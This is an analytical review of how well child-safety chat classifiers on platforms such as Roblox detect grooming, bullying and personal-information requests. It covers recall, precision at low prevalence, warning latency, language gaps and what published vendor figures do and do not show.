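The closest thing to a breakdown by harm in the Roblox study is the review of 440 conversations that the model had labelled "Absolutely UNSAFE". Kaushik and Hasan broke the results down by category:

| Category | Conversations in category | Read | Confirmed unsafe | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving off the platform | 40 | 40 | 37 | 93% |
| Bullying and harassment | 1,350 | 60 | 51 | 85% |
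| Requests for PII | 91 | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| Threats and violence | 923 | 60 | 49 | 82% |
| Profanity | 1,425 | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| Hate speech | 273 | 40 | 29 | 73% |
| Self-harm | 192 | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| Grooming | 1,255 | 80 | 54 | 68% |
| Sexual content | 1,231 | 80 | 39 | 49% |
| Total | 6,780 | 440 | 322 | 73% |

Two of the published "read" figures, 37 for moving off the platform and 120 for self-harm, don't match the confirmed and rejected counts beside them. The table instead uses 40 and 20, which match those counts and give the published total of 440.

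The last column shows precision and gives no information about recall, because the review included only conversations that the model had flagged. The model may have been right about 17 of 20 requests for PII because it recognises them well, or because it flagged only the most obvious ones.

Most of the shares are far above the 32% precision in the test, at least partly because the review covered only flags with the strongest label. Even among those, about half of the sexual-content flags were wrong. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it lists talk about being gay or lesbian as sexual content.

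Reading until no new patterns appear is a reasonable way to collect the main types of unsafe chat, but it doesn't produce a statistical estimate. Kaushik and Hasan based the number of conversations they read on how varied the conversations were, and they took one from each game and age setting per round, regardless of how much chat each setting had produced. A short review can also miss rare patterns. A pattern that occurs in one conversation in 20 has a 36% chance of not appearing in 20 randomly chosen conversations.

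The stopping rule seems to have influenced one of the study's conclusions. Kaushik and Hasan write that grooming dominates the harmful behaviour, followed by bullying and threats. That order matches the confirmed counts (54, 51 and 49), but they read more grooming conversations than bullying ones. Multiplying each category's size by its confirmed share gives about 1,150 conversations for bullying, 1,140 for profanity and 850 for grooming. These rough estimates cover only what the model flagged.

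### Recall by speaker

Recall can also depend on who is writing. In *SITO*, Tuzhykov (2026) tested Tuteliq Detect, a commercial service that receives text from a platform and returns a risk score and a recommended action. The test covered bullying, romance scams, payment fraud, gambling harm, social engineering (tricking people into giving up information or access) and money-mule recruitment (getting people to move stolen money through their own accounts), but not grooming.

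Language models wrote all 2,332 cases, of which 1,179 were harmful. Many of the harmless cases, such as a bank's genuine warning or a friendly bet, were written to resemble harmful ones. A case counted as flagged if the service recommended that someone act on it.

| Speaker | Harmful cases | Flagged | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | 814 | 774 | 95% | 93–96% |
| Victim describing ongoing harm | 258 | 232 | 90% | 86–93% |
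| Third party reporting ongoing harm | 107 | 68 | 64% | 54–72% |
| All | 1,179 | 1,074 | 91% | 89–93% |

Overall recall was 91%, but the service missed more than a third of the third-party reports. On a children's platform, such a report might come from a friend who has noticed something wrong. Whether to flag it is partly a policy choice. Tuzhykov labelled these reports harmful because a moderator should hear about them, but a platform that wanted only to catch perpetrators would care mostly about the 95%.

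The service also has settings designed for reports of harm, which Tuzhykov did not test. A later exploratory run gave each case a setting based on its channel. On conversations marked as coming from a helpline, recall fell from 93% to 88%, and four of the seven cases the service no longer flagged were third-party reports. The vendor had released a new version in the meantime, so the setting may not be the only cause.

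Many safety policies have no category for such messages. *Safety Systems Watch What the Model Says, Not What the Child Says* (2026) examines 174 categories from 17 safety taxonomies, benchmarks and policies, mostly for AI systems, and finds none that explicitly covers a child's passive disclosure of possible harm. Llama Guard's policy, for example, mentions child abuse as something a response must not encourage. The Roblox prompt similarly lists encouraging self-harm as unsafe, but not a child's own talk of self-harm. The model still flagged some of these conversations, but nobody knows how many it missed.

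Tuzhykov also found lower recall for some subtypes within categories. The service caught 89% of English bullying cases, but only 67% of those involving rumours and social exclusion. Recall was 70% for attempts to move a chat off the platform and 59% for "love bombing", winning someone's trust with intense affection. Each subtype had only 21 to 37 cases, so these estimates are imprecise. The 70% figure comes from 19 of 27 cases and has an interval of 52% to 84%. Groomers also use affection and move chats to other platforms, so these results are a reason to test the service on grooming, but they don't show how well it would detect it.

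Low recall on one harm can come from the choice of threshold rather than a failure to recognise the harm. In the English gambling cases, the service recommended no action for 14% of the harmful ones, even though every harmful case had a higher risk score than every harmless one. A different threshold for gambling could have caught all the harmful cases with no false alarms.

The service may do worse than its headline results on messages written by people. Claude and Gemini models wrote nearly all of the cases, and the service caught 89% of the harmful English cases they wrote. It caught 19 of 28, or 68%, in a small control set written by a third model family, Qwen. Tuzhykov had planned a set written by people but ran out of time. Only one person reviewed the labels, and just 20 of the 2,332 cases were set in game chat.

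The vendor, Tuteliq, engaged the software company ImproveIT Solutions for the study, and ImproveIT funded Tuzhykov. Tuteliq provided free access and checked the manuscript for factual errors, but had no editorial control. The report includes several results unflattering to Tuteliq, which is somewhat reassuring. Outsiders can request the test cases and run them on other systems, but they cannot check the service's individual answers, which Tuteliq treats as confidential.

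### When a correct flag comes too late

With grooming, the timing of a flag matters as much as the flag itself. Suppose a system flags 90 of 100 grooming chats, but 40 of those 90 only after the child has given out an address. Its recall is 90%, but only 50 of its flags came early enough that they could have prevented the disclosure.

*Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats* (Vogt, Leser and Akbik, 2021) formally defined the task of early detection. Its system reads a chat message by message and decides after each one whether to raise a warning. It can never declare a chat safe while messages are still arriving, because a predator could otherwise get past it with a long, harmless opening.

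The number of messages before the warning, *l*, is the warning latency. Vogt and colleagues used an existing metric that turns it into a penalty between 0 and 1:

penalty(*l*) = −1 + 2 / (1 + exp(−*p*(*l* − 1)))

speed = 1 − the median penalty among the grooming chats that the system caught

latency-weighted F1 = F1 × speed

The constant *p* determines how quickly the penalty grows. The usual choice would have made the penalty 0.5 at the median length of the chats, which here was 1,055 messages. Vogt and colleagues considered that far too late and chose 90 messages, by which point a typical chat contained about 20 grooming messages. With this choice, the speeds are:

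| Median number of messages before the warning | Speed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 18 | 0.90 |
| 90 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.16 |
| 500 | 0.00 |

The study's best system, based on BERT, raised a warning after a median of 18 messages in chats that averaged about 2,000 messages. Its recall was 96% and its latency-weighted F1 was 0.81.

The median can also hide late warnings. A system that warned after 18 messages in 51 of 100 chats and after 1,000 in the other 49 would still have a speed of 0.90. Reporting the share of grooming chats flagged within 50, 100 and 500 messages would show how many warnings came late. *Early cyber-grooming detection* proposes another metric, Dynamic F1-Speed, which also combines timeliness with correct classification.

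A warning can also come too early to be useful. An and colleagues retested the BERT system with a stricter rule that counts a warning as successful only if it comes on a line with a sexual topic or an attempt to arrange contact. They compared it with their own system, which they trained not to warn until such a line appears. The counts below are calculated from their published scores.

| | BERT system | An and colleagues' system |
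|---|---|---|
| Grooming chats flagged, of 69 | 69 | 68 |
| Flagged on a risky line | 15 | 59 |
| Normal chats flagged, of 11,733 | 252 | 56 |
| Published recall | 100% | 98% |
| Speed | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Latency-weighted F1 | 0.06 | 0.37 |

The published recall is misleading for both systems. An and colleagues counted a warning on the wrong line as a false alarm rather than a miss, which left those chats out of the recall calculation. The BERT system succeeded in 22% of all 69 grooming chats, and the newer one in 86%.

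The stricter rule is harsh in counting a warning one line after a risky message as a failure, since a moderator could still act on it. But the newer system's advantage does not depend only on that rule, because it also wrongly flagged far fewer normal chats. False alarms can be serious too. *Enhancing Privacy in the Early Detection of Sexual Predators* (Chehbouni, De Cock and colleagues, 2025) mentions a father who was investigated after sending a paediatrician photographs of his toddler.

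These results may not apply to game chat. The grooming chats are the decoy conversations from Perverted Justice, and each has only two participants. Vogt and colleagues argue that grooming is very rare in group chats because predators want to stay unnoticed. But Kaushik and Hasan confirmed that 54 of the conversations flagged for grooming were unsafe, all from windows that every player on the server could read. No one seems to have published a measurement of how early a detector would catch such cases.

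### Age and language

There is almost no evidence on whether detectors work equally well for children of different ages. Kaushik and Hasan recorded games in 9+ and 13+ settings but published no detection results for either. Tuzhykov sent the service no ages and replaced the "child" label in 77 conversations with "unknown" to avoid giving it a hint. Vogt and colleagues warn that young people's language changes quickly, and their data, from 2012, contains no emojis. Roblox could now measure recall by age group because its users must pass an age check before they chat.

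The published recall covers only English. The Roblox prompt included an instruction to label all non-English text safe, so a model that followed it would catch no unsafe chat in other languages. Such chat made up 33 of the 2,000 sampled conversations, which suggests about 640 in the whole corpus.

*Shieldstral* gives F1 scores by language for prompts that people write to AI systems. Some guard models lose much more than others outside English:

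| Guard model | English | Arabic | Indonesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 91.4 | 33.5 | 41.8 |
| Shieldstral | 91.4 | 77.9 | 55.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 90.1 | 85.6 | 74.5 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Safety | 88.7 | 83.1 | 77.0 |

Even a model that scores well in a language on one dataset may score poorly on another. PolyGuard leads on Arabic in this table, but its recall on the Arabic responses in *SalamahBench* was 6.7%, compared with 89.0% for Qwen3Guard. The two tests may have used different versions of PolyGuard, and the table's test scored prompts rather than responses. PolyGuard's developers also created one of the two datasets behind the table, which may have favoured their model.

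A language with less support does not always have lower recall. Tuteliq lists Ukrainian as a beta language, but it caught 93% of harmful cases written in Ukrainian and 89% of those in English. Across 238 English cases and their Ukrainian translations, it got four right only in English and seven right only in Ukrainian, a difference that could easily be chance. False alarms were more common in original Ukrainian text, at 4.3% against 1.3%. All seven of these false alarms came from harmless messages that closely copied the wording of harmful ones.

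## How do test scores carry over to live chat?

Even if a model has the same recall and false-positive rate on live chat as in a test, its precision can be far lower. When unsafe conversations are rare, the model has few to catch and many safe ones it could flag by mistake.

### Precision when unsafe chat is rare

The share of all conversations that a model flags correctly is recall × prevalence, and the share that it flags wrongly is the false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence). Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

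precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)]

In the test by Kaushik and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b with examples had a recall of 71.4% and a false-positive rate of 25.5%. The table applies these rates to a million conversations.

| Prevalence | Unsafe | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.4% (the Roblox test) | 143,600 | 102,600 | 41,000 | 218,600 | 32% |
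| 5% | 50,000 | 35,700 | 14,300 | 242,500 | 13% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 7,100 | 2,900 | 252,700 | 2.7% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 710 | 290 | 255,000 | 0.3% |

As the share of unsafe conversations falls from 14.4% in the first row to 0.1% in the last, the reviewers' workload falls by only about a fifth, from 321,000 flagged conversations to 256,000. A reviewer who spends one minute on each would find an unsafe one every three minutes at 14.4% and every six hours at 0.1%. Roblox's users produce roughly 122 million blocks of chat each day. At the last row's rate, the model would flag 31 million of them, enough to occupy about 65,000 people for eight hours.

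A flag from this model multiplies the odds that a conversation is unsafe by 2.8 (71.4% recall divided by a 25.5% false-positive rate), whatever the prevalence. If 0.1% of conversations are unsafe, the odds start at 1 to 999, and a flag raises them only to 2.8 to 999. For half of the flags to be right at that prevalence, the model would need a false-positive rate of 0.07% at the same recall, about 360 times lower than in the test.

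The 14.4% comes from live chat, so 32% is a reasonable estimate of precision for those four games under the study's broad definition of unsafe. The lower rows are more relevant to a detector that flags only grooming or classifies single messages. Such a detector would also have a different recall and false-positive rate, so the table shows only the effect of prevalence.

A detector will have lower precision when it runs after a good filter, because fewer of the messages it checks are unsafe. If 1% of raw messages are unsafe and a filter blocks 98% of those, only about 0.02% of the remaining messages are unsafe. A second detector will then have very low precision unless it almost never flags safe chat.

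### A sensitive first stage and a closer second one

Platforms usually respond by splitting moderation into two stages. A lightweight first stage with high recall discards chat that is very likely harmless, and a slower, more accurate stage judges the rest. The second stage can be a larger model, a person or both. ROOST, an organisation that promotes open-source safety tools, describes pairing fast, lightweight classifiers with models that reason about a policy.

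In a hypothetical example, the first stage has 95% recall and a 10% false-positive rate. The second has 90% recall and a 2% false-positive rate on the conversations it receives.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first stage | 950 | 99,900 | 0.9% |
| Flagged by both stages | 855 | 1,998 | 30% |

If people then read only the conversations that both stages flagged, they would read 2,853 instead of 100,850. But overall recall would fall from 95% to 85.5%, because the second stage misses 10% of the unsafe conversations that reach it.

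The example's 2% false alarm rate for the second stage is optimistic. The safe conversations that reach this stage are those the first stage flagged, so they are probably harder to recognize as safe than ordinary chat. If the rate were 10%, there would be 9,990 false alarms and precision would be 8%. Testing the second stage on a random sample of chat would not reveal this problem, so researchers need to test it on conversations the first stage flags.

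Thomas and colleagues tested a model as a first-stage filter, in simulation and on live reports at Google. The simulation had one queue for each of four policies, and each queue was half harmful and half harmless comments. The model could remove 85% to 99% of the harmless comments, depending on the policy, while keeping about 95% of the harmful ones.

The live queue consisted of users' reports, about 90% of which were harmless. In the 30-day pilot, the model judged a random sample of 2,700 items without affecting any decision. Human raters judged the same items, including those the model would have removed. Measured against their judgments, the model had 95.1% recall and would have cut the queue by 41.5%.

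These figures imply that the model would have removed about 1,110 of the 2,430 harmless items, or 46%, much less than in any of the simulations. One likely reason is that the live model used a single prompt for more than 20 policies. In an earlier test, putting just four policies into one prompt lowered the same model's accuracy by 2 to 14 percentage points. User reports may also be harder to judge, since someone has already objected to each item.

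The saving would still be useful, but the share of harmful items in the reviewers' queue would rise only from about 10% to 16%. The recall estimate rests on only about 270 harmful items, which gives a Wilson interval of 92% to 97%. The model was a version of PaLM 2, and a current model might do better.

Thomas and colleagues also simulated "rapid escalation", in which the model acts on clear violations without waiting for a person. For harassment, the model could escalate 49% of violations with a precision of 95%. But that precision again depends on half the queue being harmful. With the same recall and false-positive rate, precision would be about 69% in a queue with 10% violations and 17% in one with 1%. A platform that expected 95% precision could punish many innocent users.

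Human reviewers miss things too. In a separate pilot at Google, the model highlighted the words that had influenced its verdict, and raters' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11. The pilot compared two-week periods before and after the change, and the raters were volunteers, so other differences may have contributed. But gains that large suggest the raters had been missing a good deal.

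### How Sentinel builds a case over time

Two stages that each judge the same short block of chat can still miss grooming, because each part of it may look harmless. Roblox's Sentinel, which has run on the platform since late 2024, instead accumulates evidence about each user. Roblox describes the process roughly as follows:

1. Sentinel captures text chat in one-minute snapshots and turns each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
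2. It compares the embedding with two indexes of examples. One contains chat from users with long, clean records. The other contains 13,000 examples of chat that moderators removed for endangering children.
3. It measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A message closer to the harmful examples gets a higher risk score. Sentinel ignores messages that resemble neither index.
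4. It tracks how the user's scores are distributed over time, including their skewness.
5. If the pattern is worrying enough, Sentinel sends the case to a trained analyst. The analysts' decisions then help Roblox update the indexes.

Using Roblox's own chat for the harmless index should reduce false alarms, because the index contains the slang and game talk that a general-purpose dataset would lack.

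Skewness is the average of the cubed distances from the mean, measured in standard deviations:

skewness = average of [(score − mean) / standard deviation]³

Cubing gives a few extreme scores a very large influence. Suppose that a user sends 100 messages, and that harmless messages score 0.1 and worrying ones 0.9:

| Worrying messages | Average score | Skewness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 6.9 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.7 |
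| 50 | 0.50 | 0 |

Two worrying messages barely change the average, which would be 0.10 without them, but they make the distribution very skewed. Skewness is also fair to talkative users, since 4 worrying messages in 200 produce the same skewness as 2 in 100.

In the last row, half of the user's messages are worrying, so the distribution is symmetrical and its skewness is zero. A system that used skewness alone would therefore miss the most blatant offenders. Roblox's description suggests that Sentinel avoids this problem, because it can also flag a user whose messages closely match the harmful examples overall.

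The harmful index contains only the kinds of abuse that Roblox has already found, which is a harder problem to fix. Sentinel can detect variations on these, but analysts mostly see what it flags, so their feedback may do little to help it detect abuse that looks quite different.

### Why Sentinel's share of cases is not its recall

Roblox says Sentinel helped it submit about 1,200 reports of possible child exploitation to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the first half of 2025. The company attributed 35% of the cases it detected in that period to Sentinel's early detection. For the 12 months to August 7, 2026, the share was nearly 70%, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox open-sources three safety models through ROOST*.

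Neither figure is recall, which would be the share of all such cases on the platform, including those that nobody detected. The doubling of the share doesn't show that recall rose, either. In the invented scenarios below, there are 400 cases in each period:

| | Found by Sentinel | Found in other ways | Never found | Sentinel's share of detected cases | Sentinel's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
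| First period | 35 | 65 | 300 | 35% | 9% |
| Later, if Sentinel improves | 152 | 65 | 183 | 70% | 38% |
| Later, if other detection gets worse | 35 | 15 | 350 | 70% | 9% |

In the third row, Sentinel finds no more cases than before, but its share doubles because the platform finds half as many in total. The second row may well be closer to the truth, but Roblox's figures aren't enough to tell. Roblox also introduced age checks and new chat restrictions between the two periods, which could have changed both the number of cases and how often users reported them.

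The 1,200 reports are also hard to interpret. The number could rise because Sentinel got better, because more abuse occurred or because analysts reported weaker cases. Outsiders can't calculate Sentinel's precision without knowing how many flags the analysts dismissed.

Roblox could roughly estimate Sentinel's recall from the cases that users report. If analysts confirmed 100 such cases and Sentinel had already flagged 60 of them, the estimate would be about 60%. That probably overstates recall across all cases, because conversations that alarm a user are likely to be easier for software to detect too. Other platforms can measure recall on their own chat, since version 2.0 of Sentinel includes tools for testing it against labelled data.

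### What 98% recall means for personal information

In November 2025, Roblox reported that its PII classifier, which detects attempts to share or ask for personal information, had 98% recall on English text and an F1 of 94%. Roblox measured that recall at a 1% false-positive rate, on an internal test set of real chat labelled by safety experts, according to a footnote to the announcement.

With the footnote, this is a strong and useful result. If 1% of messages involved PII, about half of the classifier's flags would be correct, and if 0.1% did, 9% of the flags would be. The test set probably contained more PII than that, but if the F1 comes from the same test, at most about 9% of the test items involved PII. With a larger share, the F1 at the 98% threshold would have been higher than the best F1 Roblox reported.

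The classifier blocks text automatically, so its false alarms mostly block users' harmless messages rather than take up moderators' time. If it judged each of the 6.1 billion daily messages once with a 1% false-positive rate, it would wrongly block about 61 million messages a day. Roblox may use a stricter threshold in practice.

It is less clear how Roblox chose the chat for the test. If most of the PII examples came from chat that an earlier filter had flagged, the test would leave out attempts the filter had missed, and the measured recall would be too high. For training, Roblox looked for difficult cases, including messages from users whom the filter had just blocked. A test set built the same way would be harder than ordinary chat.

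In August 2026 Roblox released a second version, which also reads the surrounding conversation. Its model card compares it with the first version and several guard models. The table shows F1 scores, in per cent, next to those from November.

| Model | Internal chat, November 2025 | Refreshed internal chat, August 2026 | Synthetic public benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roblox PII, version 2 | – | 90.5 | 88.8 |
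| Roblox PII, version 1 | 94.3 | 63.4 | 64.7 |
| Shieldstral | – | 31.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 26.6 | 21.9 | 54.6 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | – | 15.6 | 66.2 |
| NemoGuard 8B | 26.3 | 14.8 | 56.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 27.7 | 12.9 | 56.2 |

Version 1 scored 31 points lower in August than in November, but on a different test. The November test was in English, while the refreshed August test may cover more languages. In August, Roblox also gave version 1 only the messages of the user being evaluated. Scores also changed for four guard models that were the same in both tests. The three in the table lost between 5 and 15 points, while the smallest, Llama Guard 3 1B, rose from 3% to 9%. These changes must come from differences between the tests, such as the kind of chat, the share of PII or the amount of context the models received.

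Changes in users' behaviour may explain some of version 1's drop in performance. Roblox acknowledges that people keep finding new ways around the filter, so a classifier can get worse without any change to its code. Running version 1 on both the old and new chat, with the same kind of input, would show how much its performance really declined.

Scores on the public benchmark are a poor guide to scores on Roblox's own chat. Qwen3Guard scores slightly higher than version 1 of Roblox's classifier on the benchmark, but version 1 scores four times as high as Qwen3Guard on Roblox's chat. A platform that used the benchmark to choose between them could easily pick the wrong one.

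Part of the gap between the two tests may come from differences in how common PII is, since F1 tends to be higher when the positive class is more common. Roblox's model card doesn't include the prevalence for either test. Roblox created the synthetic benchmark and also used synthetic chat to train version 2, so its own model may have an advantage on text in that style. The guard models are at a further disadvantage because their developers built them to detect many kinds of harm, not PII specifically.

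All the August scores are "best F1" scores. In November, Roblox explained that for models with adjustable thresholds, it reported the highest F1 that any threshold gave on the test set. Choosing a single threshold this way would probably inflate the score only slightly on the November set, which has more than 47,000 samples. But it still favors these models over those that output only a label, which have no threshold to adjust.

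A platform also has to choose its thresholds before it has labels for the chat it will screen. The model card recommends fixed thresholds of 0.60 for requests for PII, 0.55 for sharing PII and 0.10 for attempts to move a user off the platform. Measuring F1, recall and the false-positive rate at those thresholds on chat collected later would give a better estimate of live performance.

### The voice classifier's 61%

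Roblox's *Upgrading Our Voice Safety Classifier With 22 New Languages* reports that version 3 has a recall of 61% at a false-positive rate of 1%. That recall sounds much worse than 98%, but it is easier to use because it comes with a false-positive rate. At that threshold, the classifier misses 39% of violations, and readers can calculate its precision for any prevalence. Precision would be 38% if 1% of speech broke the rules and 6% if 0.1% did. Readers can't calculate precision from Sentinel's share of detected cases.

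The false-positive rate also gives an idea of the workload. The classifier judges audio in segments of up to 15 seconds, so an hour of speech contains at least 240 segments. If the 1% applies to segments, the classifier would raise about 2.4 false alarms per hour of harmless speech. Roblox users produced about 1.1 million hours of voice chat a day in 2025, so that rate would mean about 2.6 million false alarms a day.

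The 61% is an average weighted by how much people speak each language on Roblox. The classifier could therefore do badly in a rarely spoken language with almost no effect on the average. The figure also combines eight kinds of violation, from profanity to requests for PII, so it is not directly comparable with the 98%.

Roblox says the improvement over version 2 was 14% in relative terms, on the languages both versions support. If recall on those languages is also about 61%, version 2's recall was about 54%. Roblox also reports that abuse reports per hour of speech in the US fell by more than half after it launched the first version and began notifying users. The drop is encouraging, but it doesn't measure recall, because it could reflect better behaviour, fewer people bothering to report, or both.

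### Where the English score does not apply

Public reports of test scores often omit the test conditions. In PocketGamer.biz's *Roblox says "chat will remain off"*, Roblox states that its English system now catches 98% of attempts to give away risky personal details. The article leaves out the false-positive rate and the fact that the score came from an internal test set, so a result from one test reads as a claim about everything that happens on the platform.

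Roblox does not assume the score applies to Arabic. It suspended in-game chat in 12 Middle Eastern markets, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, under an agreement with telecom regulators, according to The National's *Roblox suspends in-game chat in Middle East* (2025). More than a year later, Al Shouk's *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat* (2026) reported that Arabic moderation was still inadequate and that chat remained off in the UAE.

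Arabic is hardest for the layer of Roblox's moderation that uses language models to assess intent over time, according to The National's *Roblox expands child safety controls but Middle East chat remains off* (2026). That layer has to interpret how people use the language. Roblox has said it wants models built for Arabic that can handle its dialects.

Version 2 of the PII classifier supports 189 languages, but it may not detect harm reliably in all of them. Roblox has chosen to turn chat off in most of the region, in effect flagging every message, rather than rely on a detector it doesn't trust.

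### What regulators have tested and what platforms publish

Even a perfect chat classifier can leave a child exposed, because contact doesn't have to begin with a message. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, tested Roblox in 2026 and found that adult strangers could still send children connection requests (Ars Technica, *Roblox must make changes after failing to block adults creeping on kids*, 2026). Anyone on the platform could see children's account names, interests and number of connections.

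These findings concern the platform's design. They don't estimate the classifiers' recall, but they are relevant to it because a connection request contains no conversation for a chat classifier to judge. If an adult makes contact through a request and then moves to another service, even the best chat detector may have nothing to flag.

Platforms' official reports can give many figures without showing how often their detectors are wrong. Roblox's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) lists 2.56 million moderation measures that Roblox took in the EU on its own initiative in 2025, including 1.81 million taken by automated systems alone. The report's text gives no recall, precision or false-positive rate for those systems, although Roblox publishes further data in a separate spreadsheet.

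The closest it comes to an error rate is the outcome of appeals:

| Decision under appeal | Appeals | Fully or partly reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of content | 374,241 | 120,673 | 32% |
| Suspension or closure of an account | 2,755,763 | 295,630 | 11% |

The share of all removals that were mistakes could be much lower than 32%, because people are more likely to appeal if they think they have done nothing wrong. Dividing the reversals by the number of measures wouldn't give the correct share either. Roblox received 2.76 million appeals about accounts but lists only about 600,000 account suspensions and closures on its own initiative, so the two tables must cover different sets of decisions. Appeal data also leave out unsafe content that Roblox failed to remove.

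The 2.56 million measures almost certainly leave out messages that the chat filter masks. Kaushik and colleagues recorded about 88,000 masked lines in what was probably 336 hours, or roughly 260 an hour. At that rate, a single game server running all year would produce about 2.3 million masked lines, nearly as many as the measures Roblox reported for the entire EU. The appeal figures are therefore unlikely to be much evidence about the errors of the filter that handles most of the chat.
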